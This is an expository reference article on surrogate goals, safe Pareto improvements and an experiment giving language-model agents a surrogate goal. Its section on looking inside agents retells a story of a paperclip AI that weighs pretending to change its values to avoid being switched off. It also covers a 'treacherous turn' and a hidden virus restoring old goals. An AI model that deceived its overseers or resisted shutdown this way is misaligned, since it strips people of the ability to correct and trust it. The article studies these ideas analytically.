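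Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that the advantage of commitment largely survives if players may choose at random. In this example, Bob commits himself 99.3% of the time. If Alice sees a sign that he hasn't, she puts the probability that he has at exactly 0.6. She is then indifferent between paying and refusing, and she pays 98.3% of the time. Bob gets almost exactly the 59 he would have had with a perfect sign. Alice has a reason to heed the sign because Bob occasionally bluffs; she would have none if he always committed himself. But the equilibrium in which she never pays still exists, and the calculation doesn't determine which one the players will reach.

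Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) studied how preferences evolve when people see each other's preferences always, never or with some probability. Preferences spread if they bring material success, whether or not the people who hold them are pursuing it. When everyone can see preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. When nobody can, it must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, much as if everyone cared only about material success. For outcomes in which nobody acts at random, these results also largely hold when preferences are almost always or almost never visible. One notable exception is that even a tiny chance of seeing preferences can upset an inefficient equilibrium that would otherwise be stable.

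Alice can't rely on such a small chance. As with the test, she would do better to pretend unless Bob was more than 88% likely to see her true values.

### What conduct reveals

Bob can infer Alice's original values from her conduct more easily than he can infer a surrogate goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) invokes the economic theory of revealed preference, which holds that an agent's choices show what it values. To mislead observers, an agent has to give something up, as the poacher did during the ranger's test. If Alice wants Bob to think her violin is worth little to her, she might have to leave it in an unlocked car.

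She has the opposite difficulty with a surrogate goal. Bob can't see the goal if it never affects what she does, but acting on it is a waste by her original values. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* calls this a tension between credibility and non-interference.

We can roughly estimate how much Alice must give up to be credible. Suppose that spheres sometimes threaten to turn up by accident, and that Alice can prevent each one by giving up 1 unit. If she is sincere, she always does. If she is pretending, she does so only half the time, because she can't tell when Bob is watching. Each time Bob sees her prevent a sphere, the odds that she is sincere double. If half of all claimants are pretending, the odds start at 1 to 1, and Bob needs 11 to 1. The odds reach 8 to 1 after three occasions and 16 to 1 after four, so he needs to see four.

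By her original values, Alice has lost 4 by convincing Bob, out of the 12 she would gain from a surrogate goal. But if she is sincere, she will continue after the fourth occasion, and by the twelfth she will have lost the whole gain. A more careful pretender would also prevent all the spheres, since losing 4 is much better than losing 100. Bob can therefore detect pretenders by their conduct only if they are careless or don't know what he is looking for.

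### Signals a pretender won't pay for

Proof of stolen data is believable when forging it would cost a bluffer more than he could gain, and the same rule applies to other costly signals. In the textbook example in *Signalling*, some workers produce 2 and others 5.5, and employers can't tell them apart. If employers pay educated workers 5.5 and the others 2, education raises a worker's wage by 3.5. When education costs the abler workers less than 3.5 and the less able workers more, only the abler ones get it, and employers can trust it as a sign of ability even if it teaches nothing useful.

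Talk can also be a costly signal if the speaker loses something by lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyses a model in which the speaker loses least by telling the truth, and each further step away from it adds a larger loss than the last. If lying to Bob would hurt Alice by more than the 80 it could save her, he could believe her when she said that his threat would harm her by only 20. A strong enough conscience would have this effect, provided that Bob knew she had one.

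A separating signal for a surrogate goal would have to cost a pretender more than 100 and a sincere target less than 12. Alice might manage this with a forfeit, one of Ellsberg's remedies for an implausible threat. She deposits 110 with a third party and loses it if she refuses to pay when someone threatens her with a sphere. If she is sincere, she would have paid anyway, so the arrangement costs her nothing. If she is pretending, she loses 110 whether she refuses or pays. A slightly larger forfeit would make her prefer to pay, so Bob would not need to know whether she really cares about spheres.

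But this also takes away everything she hoped to gain by pretending. For Bob's purposes, the forfeit makes her pretence a real modification. The third party must also return the money if Alice tries to pay and something goes wrong. Otherwise she would lose 110 whether or not Bob carried out his threat, which is worse than the 100 she would have lost without a surrogate goal. And if she could secretly arrange to get the money back after a refusal, she would be pretending again.

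### Looking inside

The most direct evidence of an agent's real values would come from examining whatever determines its choices. Nobody can do this with Alice, but it might be possible with an artificial agent. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* suggests that advanced AI systems could be built with goals that everyone can see. A surrogate goal could then be credible even if it never affected the system's behavior.

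Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants only to produce paperclips. When it reaches roughly human intelligence, its programmers become afraid of it and ask how it can reassure them. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but sees that it would break the promise once it no longer feared being switched off, and that they would probably realise this. It also considers pretending to change its utility function, but calculates that, at its current level of intelligence, the risk of being caught is high enough that pretending would reduce its expected number of paperclips. So it really changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

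The story gives no figures for this decision, so the ones here are illustrative. Let V be the number of paperclips the AI would produce if it deceived everyone successfully. Suppose it would produce V/2 after a real change, and none if its programmers caught it pretending and switched it off. If they would catch it with probability z, it would produce (1 − z)V on average by pretending, so it does better to change when z is above 1/2. If it would produce only V/3 after a real change, z would have to be above 2/3. The more the programmers ask it to give up, the better they must be at detecting pretence. If the AI gets better at deceiving them before it has changed, z falls and may no longer be high enough to deter it from pretending.

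In the story, the programmers then read about the "treacherous turn", in which an AI pretends to be friendly until it is too powerful to stop. The AI responds by rewriting its code to make its goals easier to understand without changing them. Miller and colleagues also suggest that agents could show each other their code, or submit it to a program that reveals only their utility functions. They expect many such agents to favour utility functions that others can easily verify.

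Once inspection is possible, refusing it can also be informative. If Bob could check how much his threat would hurt Alice, a target whose harm was 20 would let him, and he would conclude that anyone who refused would be harmed more. Economists call this unravelling. It works less well for a surrogate goal, because pretenders and sincere targets would both refuse. Alice therefore has to arrange both the inspection and the announcement before she adopts the surrogate goal.

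A target can also lose money by being easy to inspect. As the first example showed, a Bob who knew Alice's utility function would never settle for 20 when the harm to her was 100. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about an AI that defends a castle. An attacker who can't tell whether the castle is strong or weak raids the fields around it. If everyone knows that the AI can't lie, he leaves a strong castle alone and destroys a weak one. When the two are equally likely, the AI is better off being able to lie if a raid harms it less than half as much as losing the castle. So a program that confirmed Alice's surrogate goal and concealed everything else would suit her better than one that revealed her whole utility function.

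An inspection shows only what an agent values at the time. If the agent can rewrite its utility function, its past conduct and reputation tell others less about what it values now, although they may be able to predict some changes because the agent makes them to influence other people. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that really changes its values but hides a virus near its code that will later restore the old ones. The changed agent would not want its old values back, so it might spend resources searching for anything its earlier self had hidden. The AI in the story searches because it suspects that its earlier self may have given it false memories.

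If Alice were such an agent, her earlier self would gain from the trick only if she changed back before Bob made his threat. She would then refuse to pay for the sphere, just as a pretender would. Even a perfect inspection would show only what she valued that day, so when Bob made his threat, he could be no more confident that she cared about the sphere than that she hadn't changed back. If he thought the probability that she had changed back was above 1/12, he would threaten her life.

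## A caravan, bandits and mock weapons

Alice's change of values protects her only while it lasts, and Bob can't be sure that she won't change back. She could instead appoint someone to deal with him and bind that person by contract. Game theorists call this delegation. Alice is then the principal, and her representative might be a lawyer, a government commission or a computer program. If Bob can read the representative's instructions, he can predict the response to a threat without working out what Alice cares about. But Alice chose those instructions, and he may wonder what she would have chosen if he hadn't been able to read them.

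### Two countries and a desert

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a commission, which either sends the army to demand the desert or gives up the desert and keeps the army at home to guard the border. If both demand the desert, they fight a ruinous war. The first number in each cell is the first country's payoff.

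| | Second country demands | Second country yields |
|---|---|---|
| **First country demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **First country yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The governments trust their commissions' judgement but can't predict it. In one equilibrium of the game the first country gets the desert, and in another the second does. Even two expert commissions may fail to settle on the same equilibrium.

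The countries could also do without armies and send only their leaders. If both unarmed leaders demanded the desert, there would be no war and each country would get 1. The other payoffs would be the same as in the table. Neither country will disarm alone, because an armed country would invade an unarmed one, which gives the invader 5 and the victim −5.

So each government gives its commission a conditional instruction. If the other commission has a matching instruction, it should raise no army, and choose between demanding and yielding as if a clash between the two leaders were worth −3. Otherwise it should send the army to demand the desert. With matching instructions, the commissions face the same table as before and should make the same choices. The only difference is that a harmless dispute replaces any war. Neither country gains by changing its instruction alone, because it would then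 face an army and get at most 0, while every outcome of the agreement gives it at least 0.

In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert one time in four. War then breaks out one time in sixteen, and each country gets 0.75 on average. The new instructions raise that average to 1. But the governments don't need to estimate the probability of war, because whatever it is, they can't lose by giving the new instructions.

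Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. Let Π(G) be the outcome when the representatives play the game G, and let u give the principals' true utilities. Telling the representatives to play a different game Gˢ is a safe Pareto improvement if, with certainty,

u(Π(Gˢ)) ≥ u(Π(G))

for every principal. Having them play Gˢ must leave nobody worse off than the original game would have done, however the representatives happen to play.

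To prove that a change is safe, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about representatives:

1. They never choose a strictly dominated action, which is one that does worse than some alternative whatever the other side does. Removing such actions from a game doesn't change how they play the rest of it.
2. Once those actions are gone, they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

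In the desert game, the first assumption rules out going unarmed without an agreement. The second implies that the commissions will treat a dispute between leaders as they would have treated one between armies. The second assumption is more doubtful, since people often settle on an option because of its name or associations. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that it may not apply where such context matters. Their later paper, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), uses assumptions of this kind to help a single principal choose which game a group of agents will play, without predicting which equilibrium the group will reach.

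Sometimes only one side has to change its instructions. In an example from the 2021 paper, two owners each send a robot to work on one of two projects. The second robot manages a resource that both need. The first robot does better by stealing it, so the second restricts access, which slows them both down. The first owner then forbids her robot to steal and adjusts its payoffs so that it chooses between the projects as it would have before. The second robot stops restricting access, and both owners gain, although the second owner has promised nothing. A surrogate goal is meant to work similarly, since only the target has to change.

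### Guns and water guns

The same method applies to threats in a game with a real gun and a water gun. The threatener can either commit to shooting or bluff. The analysis starts with the target's payoff.

| | Real gun, committed | Real gun, bluffing | Water gun, committed | Water gun, bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target ignores all threats** | −100, −20 | 0, −3 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Target gives in to a real gun only** | −10, 10 | −10, 7 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
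| **Target gives in to either gun** | −10, 10 | −10, 7 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |

People don't normally hand over money to someone with a water gun, so a threatener brings a real gun. Suppose both sides tell their representatives to use only the water gun and to behave as if it were real. If the target would have ignored a committed threatener, she is sprayed with water instead of shot, and the payoffs rise from −100 and −20 to −1 and −1. A bluffer gains 3 whether or not she gives in, because he no longer brings a real gun. If she would have given in to a committed threatener, nothing changes.

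Strict dominance doesn't rule out the water gun in the original game, because if the target ignores the threat, the threatener loses nothing by bluffing with a water gun but always loses something by threatening with a real one. We therefore also have to assume that, without an agreement, the threatener would never use a water gun and the target would never give in to one. The water gun has the same purpose as the platinum sphere, but here the threatener has agreed to use it.

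### The caravan

Water guns leave nobody worse off if the target gives in to them exactly as often as she would have given in to real guns. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda cites an earlier objection to relying on this, whose main example is a merchant who sends a caravan through a forest where bandits live.

The goods are worth 10, and each side normally spends 1 on food. Bandits who leave the caravan alone can forage and spend nothing on food. If they ambush it and the driver gives in, the commotion ruins goods worth 2 and the two sides split the rest, so each gets (10 − 2)/2 − 1 = 3. If the driver resists, the fight destroys all the goods and injures both sides. The merchant's payoff comes first.

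| | Bandits demand a share | Bandits leave the caravan alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver gives in** | 3, 3 | 9, 0 |
| **Driver resists** | −2, −2 | 9, 0 |

In one equilibrium, the bandits demand a share and the driver gives in. In others, they leave the caravan alone because he is too likely to resist. If he resists with probability q, a demand gives the bandits an average payoff of 3 − 5q, so they stay away when q is at least 3/5. The example treats the first equilibrium as the normal one because people who never ambushed anyone would be unlikely to become bandits.

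The bandits now come with mock weapons. If the driver gives in, nothing is trampled and each side gets 10/2 − 1 = 4. If he resists, the caravan travels on unharmed and the bandits waste 1 on food. The payoffs in brackets are the ones the driver and the bandits have orders to act on.

| | Bandits demand with mock weapons | Bandits leave the caravan alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver gives in** | 4, 4 (treated as 3, 3) | 9, 0 |
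| **Driver resists** | 9, −1 (treated as −2, −2) | 9, 0 |

The bracketed payoffs match the original game, so by the second assumption the driver and the bandits should play as before. Each outcome is at least as good for both sides as the one it replaces, which makes the agreement a safe Pareto improvement.

### The merchant's choice of driver

But the merchant also decides what kind of driver to send, and he does so knowing about the mock weapons. Suppose he tells the driver either to give in or to resist, while the bandit leader decides which weapons his men will carry.

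| | Real weapons | Mock weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Merchant tells driver to give in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Merchant tells driver to resist** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The bandits do better with mock weapons whatever the driver's orders are. They get 4 rather than 3 if he gives in, and −1 rather than −2 if he resists, so they never carry real weapons in equilibrium. Against mock weapons, the merchant gets 9 if the driver resists and 4 if he gives in, so the merchant orders the driver to resist. This is the only equilibrium, and it leaves the bandits with −1. They would have got 3 if nobody had thought of mock weapons.

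The agreement was safe for any fixed orders to the driver, but it gave the merchant a reason to change them. Similarly, people with insurance may take less care because a loss would cost them less, which economists call moral hazard.

This is the problem of pretence again, but reading the driver's instructions won't expose it. A good enough test could have caught Alice pretending to dread the sphere, but the driver isn't pretending. He resists mock weapons and would resist real ones too, as the agreement requires. The merchant is the one pretending, because he would never have sent this driver to face real weapons.

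The merchant may not even intend to deceive anyone. Suppose many merchants and bandit gangs meet at random, and strategies that bring in more become more common. Gangs with mock weapons do better than gangs with real ones, so mock weapons spread. Then drivers who resist bring home more than drivers who give in, so resistance spreads too.

Once more than half of the gangs have switched to mock weapons, every merchant does better to order his driver to resist. Suppose a share e of the gangs still carry real weapons and a merchant can't tell which. A driver who resists brings him 9(1 − e) − 2e on average, and one who gives in brings him 4(1 − e) + 3e. The first is larger when e is below 1/2. When merchants order resistance, gangs that kept their real weapons get −2 instead of 3.

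### Bandits who quit and bandits who refuse

Bandits who can earn 1 as farmers won't stay in the forest for −1. If the merchant's driver resists with probability q, an ambush with mock weapons earns them 4 − 5q, which is no more than 1 when q is at least 3/5. In every equilibrium, the bandits quit, the driver has orders to resist with probability at least 3/5, and the merchant gets 9.

Most people would welcome this result because the bandits do nothing useful. Suppose instead that rangers live off a share of the goods and keep the forest clear of monsters. If they leave, a caravan that sets out loses 1, so the merchant stays at home and gets 0, while the rangers get 1 elsewhere. Without mock weapons, there was an equilibrium in which the driver gave in and each side got 3, but with them, the rangers leave and trade stops in the only equilibrium.

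The bandits can avoid all this if they commit first and the merchant sees their choice. If they commit to real weapons, he orders the driver to give in and they get 3. If they commit to mock weapons, he orders the driver to resist and they get −1. They therefore keep real weapons, although both sides would prefer an outcome that gives each of them 4. The same holds if the merchant can predict their choice perfectly.

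A smaller chance of discovery can also be enough. Suppose the merchant expects real weapons and has told his driver to give in, but will discover a switch to mock weapons with probability t, in time to change the order. Switching then brings the bandits 4(1 − t) − t = 4 − 5t, which is less than 3 when t is above 1/5. They keep real weapons if the chance of discovery is higher than that. If it is lower, they want to switch, but a merchant who understands this will order resistance without waiting for evidence. (This threshold and the calculation in the next paragraph are original to this reference.)

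Repeated dealings can make the agreement hold. If the merchant's driver resists mock weapons once, the merchant gains 5 on that trip. If the bandits then go back to real weapons for good, he gets 3 instead of 4 on every later trip, so resisting is a mistake if he expects more than five later trips. This works only if the bandits recognise the merchant when he comes back, and keeping the agreement is only one of many equilibria.

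### What the merchant has to promise

A merchant might promise that his driver will respond to mock weapons as he would to real ones. A driver who always resists both would fulfil that promise, so it is worth nothing to the bandits. They also need the merchant to promise that he will choose the driver's orders as if only real weapons existed. If he keeps this stronger promise, the driver gives in and both sides get 4. A merchant with a reputation for keeping it might do better than his rivals, because bandits could use mock weapons on him and real ones on everyone else.

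The stronger promise is hard to check, however. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements that rest on promises whose breach is visible when the game is played, such as a promise to disarm. The bandits' promise is of this kind, since anyone they ambush can see what they are carrying. The merchant's promise isn't, because if a driver resists, the merchant might have sent him even without the mock weapons. The longer mock weapons have been in use, the harder it is to say what the merchant would have done without them.

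Oesterheld replied that he and Conitzer had been aware of the problem and that their paper had given it little space. He agreed that it could be serious, for example if someone who planned to hand his affairs to an AI in twenty years made many decisions differently in the meantime because he expected the AI to have a surrogate goal. But he thought the condition was realistic in other cases. An agent that changes its own values immediately will make all its later decisions with the new values, and a one-off interaction leaves few other decisions to adjust.

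Oesterheld's main example is a dispute between two people who send lawyers. Each client signs a contract to pay the lawyer only in proportion to the payoffs of the modified game. The lawyers may know that their clients don't mind water guns. Even if a client begs his lawyer never to give in, the lawyer earns more by ignoring him. The client might look for a more aggressive lawyer, but Oesterheld doubted that the client could easily tell who was aggressive, and the client might simply use his usual lawyer.

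The ban on other payments is essential. Suppose the driver's contract gives him a tenth of the bracketed payoffs, so that he earns 0.3 if he gives in to mock weapons and loses 0.2 if he resists. Resisting leaves him 0.5 worse off and the merchant 5 better off. A secret bonus of 1 for resisting would therefore benefit them both, and the bandits, who can read only the contract, would not know about it. To rule this out, the bandits would have to be able to check the merchant's payments as well as the driver's contract.

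### When each side wants to take part

Even if an agreement would leave everyone better off, each side must decide separately whether to join. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes three worries that might keep an agent out. Others who join may bargain harder because conflict would now do them less harm, as the merchant did. Those who refuse to join may bargain harder against anyone who is willing. And the two sides may insist on different improvements, which brings back the bargaining problem that the agreement was supposed to make less dangerous.

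*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which none of these worries stops an agent from joining. The representatives are computer programs that can read each other's code. In the paper's example, two people's programs have to agree on a time to meet. The first slot gives the two people payoffs of 3 and 1, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 each. If the programs choose different slots, both get 0. Each person thinks the other's program will probably yield to a stubborn one, so both submit stubborn programs and they don't meet.

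They would do better with what DiGiovanni and colleagues call renegotiation programs. Each such program contains a default, which is the program its owner would otherwise have submitted, and works as follows:

1. If the other program can't renegotiate, it plays its default.
2. If the other program can, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, it plays its part of the improvement.
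4. If they don't, it does what its default would have done against the other default.

Here the programs wouldn't meet if both kept to their stubborn defaults, so they can move to the third slot and get 1 each. Each can read the other's code to check what it would have done without renegotiation, so neither has to rely on a promise.

An agent will want to use a renegotiation program if it is certain that nobody punishes renegotiation. This means that when two programs fail to agree on an improvement, the other program responds to the renegotiation program as it would have responded to that program's default. Adding renegotiation then either improves the result or leaves it unchanged. DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that anyone would punish a program for making an offer that doesn't change how the program treats those who decline.

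The Center on Long-Term Risk supports this with a further argument. Suppose a merchant offers a mild fallback only to bandits who don't bargain harder against merchants who make such offers. Bandits who bargained harder would lose the fallback, so they would have no reason to do it. But this works only if the bandits respond to the details of the offer. They might instead notice only that the merchant likes agreements, and demand more from all merchants who do.

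DiGiovanni and colleagues deal with disagreements over which improvement to use by letting each program accept a set of outcomes that can depend on the other program's set. Under a similar assumption about punishment, they show that agents will accept enough outcomes for each to get at least its worst payoff from any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other makes one side better off without hurting another. In the meeting example, this guarantees each person a payoff of 1, but no more, because someone who is confident enough may still hold out for his favourite slot.

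The proof may need repair. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three researchers worked, notes that the program in the paper offers its fallback unconditionally, so the other side has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional seems to solve this, but the Center had not yet formally confirmed that it does.

In the caravan example, the efficient outcomes are leaving the caravan alone (9 for the merchant, 0 for the bandits), sharing the goods peacefully (4 each), and lotteries between the two. The merchant's worst efficient payoff is therefore 4 and the bandits' is 0, so the guarantee would keep the bandits from ending up with −1 but wouldn't give them back the 3 they had before.

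All of this concerns agents who know each other's payoffs. If they don't, an agent may refuse an improvement that would benefit it, to seem tougher than it is and get a better offer next time. Each side could instead report its payoffs privately to a trusted third party, who would replace bad outcomes with better ones without revealing the replacements in advance. But when the same agents meet repeatedly, accepting or refusing such an arrangement can still reveal something about their values.

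### Participation and foreknowledge

The bandits want to know that their willingness to use mock weapons hasn't made the merchant bolder. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two ways to make this condition precise.

- **Participation independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side had not taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that the other side would not take part.

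The Center's example is an agent that demands 60% of a pie whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. Its demand meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose the other side always demands 50%. The two demands add up to 110%, so they conflict. The other side is glad it took part, because the conflict is mild instead of severe. But if the first agent had known that the other side would refuse to take part, it would have demanded 50% and there would have been no conflict.

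The merchant is in the same position as the first agent. His driver resists both real and mock weapons, so the merchant satisfies participation independence. Once the driver is on the road, the bandits do better to bring mock weapons, since they lose 1 instead of 2. But if the merchant had known that they would bring real weapons, he would have ordered the driver to give in, so he violates foreknowledge independence. Participation independence therefore ensures that the bandits don't regret joining, given the driver they face, but the merchant can still send a bolder driver because he expects them to join.

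The Center hasn't settled whether agents should insist on the second condition, foreknowledge independence. In the setting that DiGiovanni and colleagues studied, where everyone commits independently and at the same time, participation independence and the assumptions about punishment are enough to make each side want to join. The Center says that the precise argument for also requiring foreknowledge independence is less clear, though some researchers consider it important. One advantage is that an agent who meets it makes the same demands as if it couldn't rely on an agreement, so if the other side refuses to join, the attempt hasn't made a real conflict more likely. A merchant who sent a bold driver would lose his goods if the bandits had real weapons.

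Both definitions are provisional and depend on what an agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. The Center also wants to know what happens when one side commits first. In unpublished work, it has found that the main argument doesn't seem to require simultaneous commitments, but it hasn't checked this precisely.

A surrogate goal might make some of the checking unnecessary. If the merchant handed the whole decision to a driver who dreaded mock weapons as much as real ones, the bandits might need to check only that his fear was real, because he would have his own reasons not to bargain recklessly. For this to work, the merchant would probably have to appoint the driver before making any other bargaining commitments, since a merchant who doesn't fear mock weapons would order more resistance than the driver would choose. The bandits would still have to ask whether the merchant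 had picked an unusually brave driver.

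## Language-model agents given a surrogate goal

The merchant in the forest needed a driver who feared mock weapons as much as real ones, but he couldn't create that fear by ordering it. This may be easier with a language model, a program that learns to predict text and can use that ability to answer questions or make decisions for a user. Its owner can write its instructions, train it further and control what it reads before it decides. Oesterheld and colleagues tried all three ways of giving language models a surrogate goal. They published their results in April 2026 and knew of no earlier experiment on the subject.

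### Rumours or burned money

The surrogate goal was to prevent threateners from burning their own money. An agent with this goal should respond to a threat to burn $100 exactly as it would to a threat to spend $100 on harming its user. The threatener loses the same amount either way, but burning the money doesn't harm the user. The researchers first aimed for identical responses to the two threats, partly because they thought this would be harder to achieve than making an agent favour surrogate threats.

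In one scenario, David runs a restaurant and has refused to buy a listing in ScamCo's directory. ScamCo says that unless he buys one, it will "start spreading damaging rumors about his business", at a stated cost to itself. In the surrogate version, it threatens instead to burn the same amount "of their own money". Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The agent decides whether the target should give in.

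GPT-4 wrote 101 such scenarios from a list of topics that included shoplifting, trade wars and military coups. People then reviewed each scenario twice and corrected most of them.

In early trials, some models never gave in to threats. Such a model would pass the test without a surrogate goal, because it would refuse both kinds of threat. The researchers therefore instructed the models to act rationally for the user, always give in to highly effective threats and never give in to harmless ones. These instructions partly determined how often the agents gave in, so the experiment is a poor guide to how language models would respond to extortion in ordinary use.

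### Measuring the difference

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers collected 20 answers to each version of a scenario. Let p be the probability that the original model gives in to the ordinary threat, and p′ the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The main measure is the average of

(p′ − p)²

over the scenarios. It is 0 if the agent treats the surrogate threat exactly as it used to treat the ordinary one.

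With only 20 answers, the researchers could estimate these probabilities only roughly. Suppose a model gives in to each of two threats half the time. The observed rates will usually differ by chance, and their squared difference will average 0.025, as if the probabilities were 16 percentage points apart. The researchers therefore subtracted an estimate of this sampling error from the squared difference. The corrected figure is right on average, but it can be negative when the true difference is small.

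Even after the correction, the measure is not very precise. If all the scenarios were like this one, the average over 101 of them would have a standard error of about 0.0035. An agent whose probability of giving in was wrong by 6 points in every scenario would score about the same. With 32 scenarios, the number used to test the fine-tuned models, the standard error would be about 0.006, which corresponds to 8 points. The errors are smaller for models that nearly always give in or nearly always refuse. (The calculations in this section are original to this reference unless otherwise stated.)

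The measure also ignores the direction of the difference, which matters a great deal to a threatener. The researchers gave GPT-4 an example to imitate in which an airline demands a $30,000 cut in an airport's landing fees. If the airport refuses, the airline will cancel a route at a cost to itself of $100,000. Suppose the airport's agent gives in to this threat 90% of the time. The airline gains an average of

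0.9 × 30,000 − 0.1 × 100,000 = 17,000.

If the agent gives in to a threat to burn $100,000 only 87% of the time, the airline gains an average of $13,100 from making that threat, so it will threaten the route instead. A gap of 3 points adds only 0.0009 to the squared difference, but it is enough to stop the surrogate goal from attracting the threat.

The agent could offset the gap with the kind of discount described earlier, by giving in just as often when the airline threatened to burn less money. If the agent gave in 87% of the time, the airline would prefer the surrogate threat if it had to burn less than $70,000. If the agent gave in 93% of the time, the airline would prefer the surrogate threat without a discount, but the airport would pay more often.

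### Four methods

The simplest method is to give the model written instructions (a prompt) before each scenario. The prompt explains surrogate goals and instructs the model to treat $1,000 burned by a threatener like $1,000 spent on harming the user. It also gives examples of what counts as a surrogate threat, such as a threat to burn money, and what doesn't, such as a threat to spend it on ice cream.

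The prompt gives no examples of correct decisions, because the model has to match a probability. If a model normally gives in to a threat one time in four, it might need to see one example of giving in and three of refusing. The same examples would be wrong for a model that normally gives in half the time.

The second method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 to give surrogate threats the same answers it had given to the matching ordinary threats. They used about two thirds of the scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing. The answers included the model's reasoning, so it might learn to respond to a threat to burn money by discussing the damage rumours would do. Fine-tuning worked surprisingly well, perhaps because the two versions of each scenario were so similar.

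In other versions of the fine-tuning, the researchers used answers written by GPT-4, a more capable model, and discarded some so that the share giving in matched GPT-3.5's. For example, if GPT-3.5 gave in 2 times in 10 and GPT-4 gave in 5 times in 10, they would keep two GPT-4 answers in which it gave in for every eight in which it refused. GPT-3.5 did better when trained on its own answers than on GPT-4's.

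The third method divides the work into three steps:

1. **Detection:** the model decides whether the text contains a threat by someone to burn his own money.
2. **Translation:** if it does, the model rewrites the text so that the threatener would spend the same amount on carrying out an ordinary threat.
3. **Response:** the model answers the rewritten text, or the original text if it found no such threat.

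A separate program passes the text from one step to the next. The fourth method follows the same steps but uses a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned for translation on 71 of the scenarios.

### Why the steps are separate

Each step takes place in a new context, which is all the text the model can see when it answers. In the third step, David's agent reads only that ScamCo will spread rumours. If it could also see the original threat, it might realise that David would lose nothing and tell him to refuse. The surrogate goal would then be a pretence, even if David had meant it to be real.

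Oesterheld and colleagues also suspected that explaining surrogate goals might make the model answer in the style of a game theory text. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gives this concern some support. In tests with 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, language models acted more selfishly when the problem was presented in formal game-theoretic terms. But a selfish agent may still give in to a threat, so this doesn't show that such language would make an agent refuse more often. The surrogate-goal experiment didn't compare running its three steps in separate contexts with running them in a single conversation, so we don't know how much the separation helped.

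If detection and translation were perfect, the agent would respond to a surrogate threat as it would to an ordinary one. Suppose instead that it normally gives in to 80% of threats but fails to detect one surrogate threat in twenty. It treats the missed ones as harmless threats to burn money and refuses them, as instructed, so it gives in to only 76% of surrogate threats overall. A threatener who sees such a refusal can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or was only pretending to have the surrogate goal.

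In this procedure, the surrogate goal is a property of the whole program, which gives in to threats against that goal at the right rate. The model itself does not need to care about burned money. For a threatener's purposes, the modification is real, but the agent's owner can undo it by removing the translation step.

### Results and side effects

Fine-tuning did best at making the agents respond to surrogate threats as they originally responded to ordinary ones. The three-step method was close behind, and both did much better than the prompt.

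| | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Match between surrogate and ordinary threats** | Much worse than the others | Best | Close second |
| **Change in responses to ordinary threats** | Substantial | None detected | None detected |
| **Typical change when no threat was involved** | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without | About 9 points | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
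| **Loss of general ability** | Large for some models | Little or none | Little or none |

The changes in the third row are square roots of average squared differences, so they are approximate. The researchers note that the figures for the three-step method have a standard deviation in a similar range.

Fine-tuning's small lead is weak evidence that it is the better method. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5 and tested the result on 32 scenarios, whereas they tried the three-step method on several models. GPT-3.5 also performed the three-step method badly because it often refused to translate surrogate threats, which left usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The model may have refused because translating meant writing a threat to do real harm. If it refused the nastiest cases most often, the remaining 55 are a misleading measure of how well the method works.

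To test for side effects, the researchers made another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. In 950, the money might burn by accident, and in the other 266, somebody meant to burn it. The agent could try to save the money or do something else. An agent that cared too much about burned money might, for example, waste its user's resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. Some scenarios were deliberately tricky, such as one in which a bush fire was "threatening" a house full of money.

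The three-step method should change nothing in these cases unless the model wrongly detects a threat. This makes it the safest method for the user, but it also means threateners can't learn about the surrogate goal from the agent's everyday behaviour.

The researchers also tested general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Under the prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some of these tests, while GPT-4, a similarly capable model, did not. A quick look at the answers suggested that Claude did worse mostly because it refused more questions.

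Another test measured whether the models agreed with statements expressing various attitudes and ambitions. The methods had little or no effect on their answers, but this is weak evidence. Because of refusals, only 197 of the 2,200 statements had answers from every combination of model and method. None of the 197 came from the group about wanting to acquire wealth, where a goal about money might have been most likely to have an effect.

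### Giving in to pointless threats

In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this could come from the models' training text. If someone in a story threatens to bake nine very salty loaves unless he is paid $100, he probably has some reason to think his victim would hate this. A model continuing the story may therefore reasonably predict that the victim will pay.

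The threat is then evidence of what the target cares about. Suppose only one person in a hundred minds salty bread, but threateners are 50 times as likely to use this threat against someone who does. About one in three of the people they threaten with it will mind salty bread. An agent that knew nothing else about its user might reasonably take the threat seriously.

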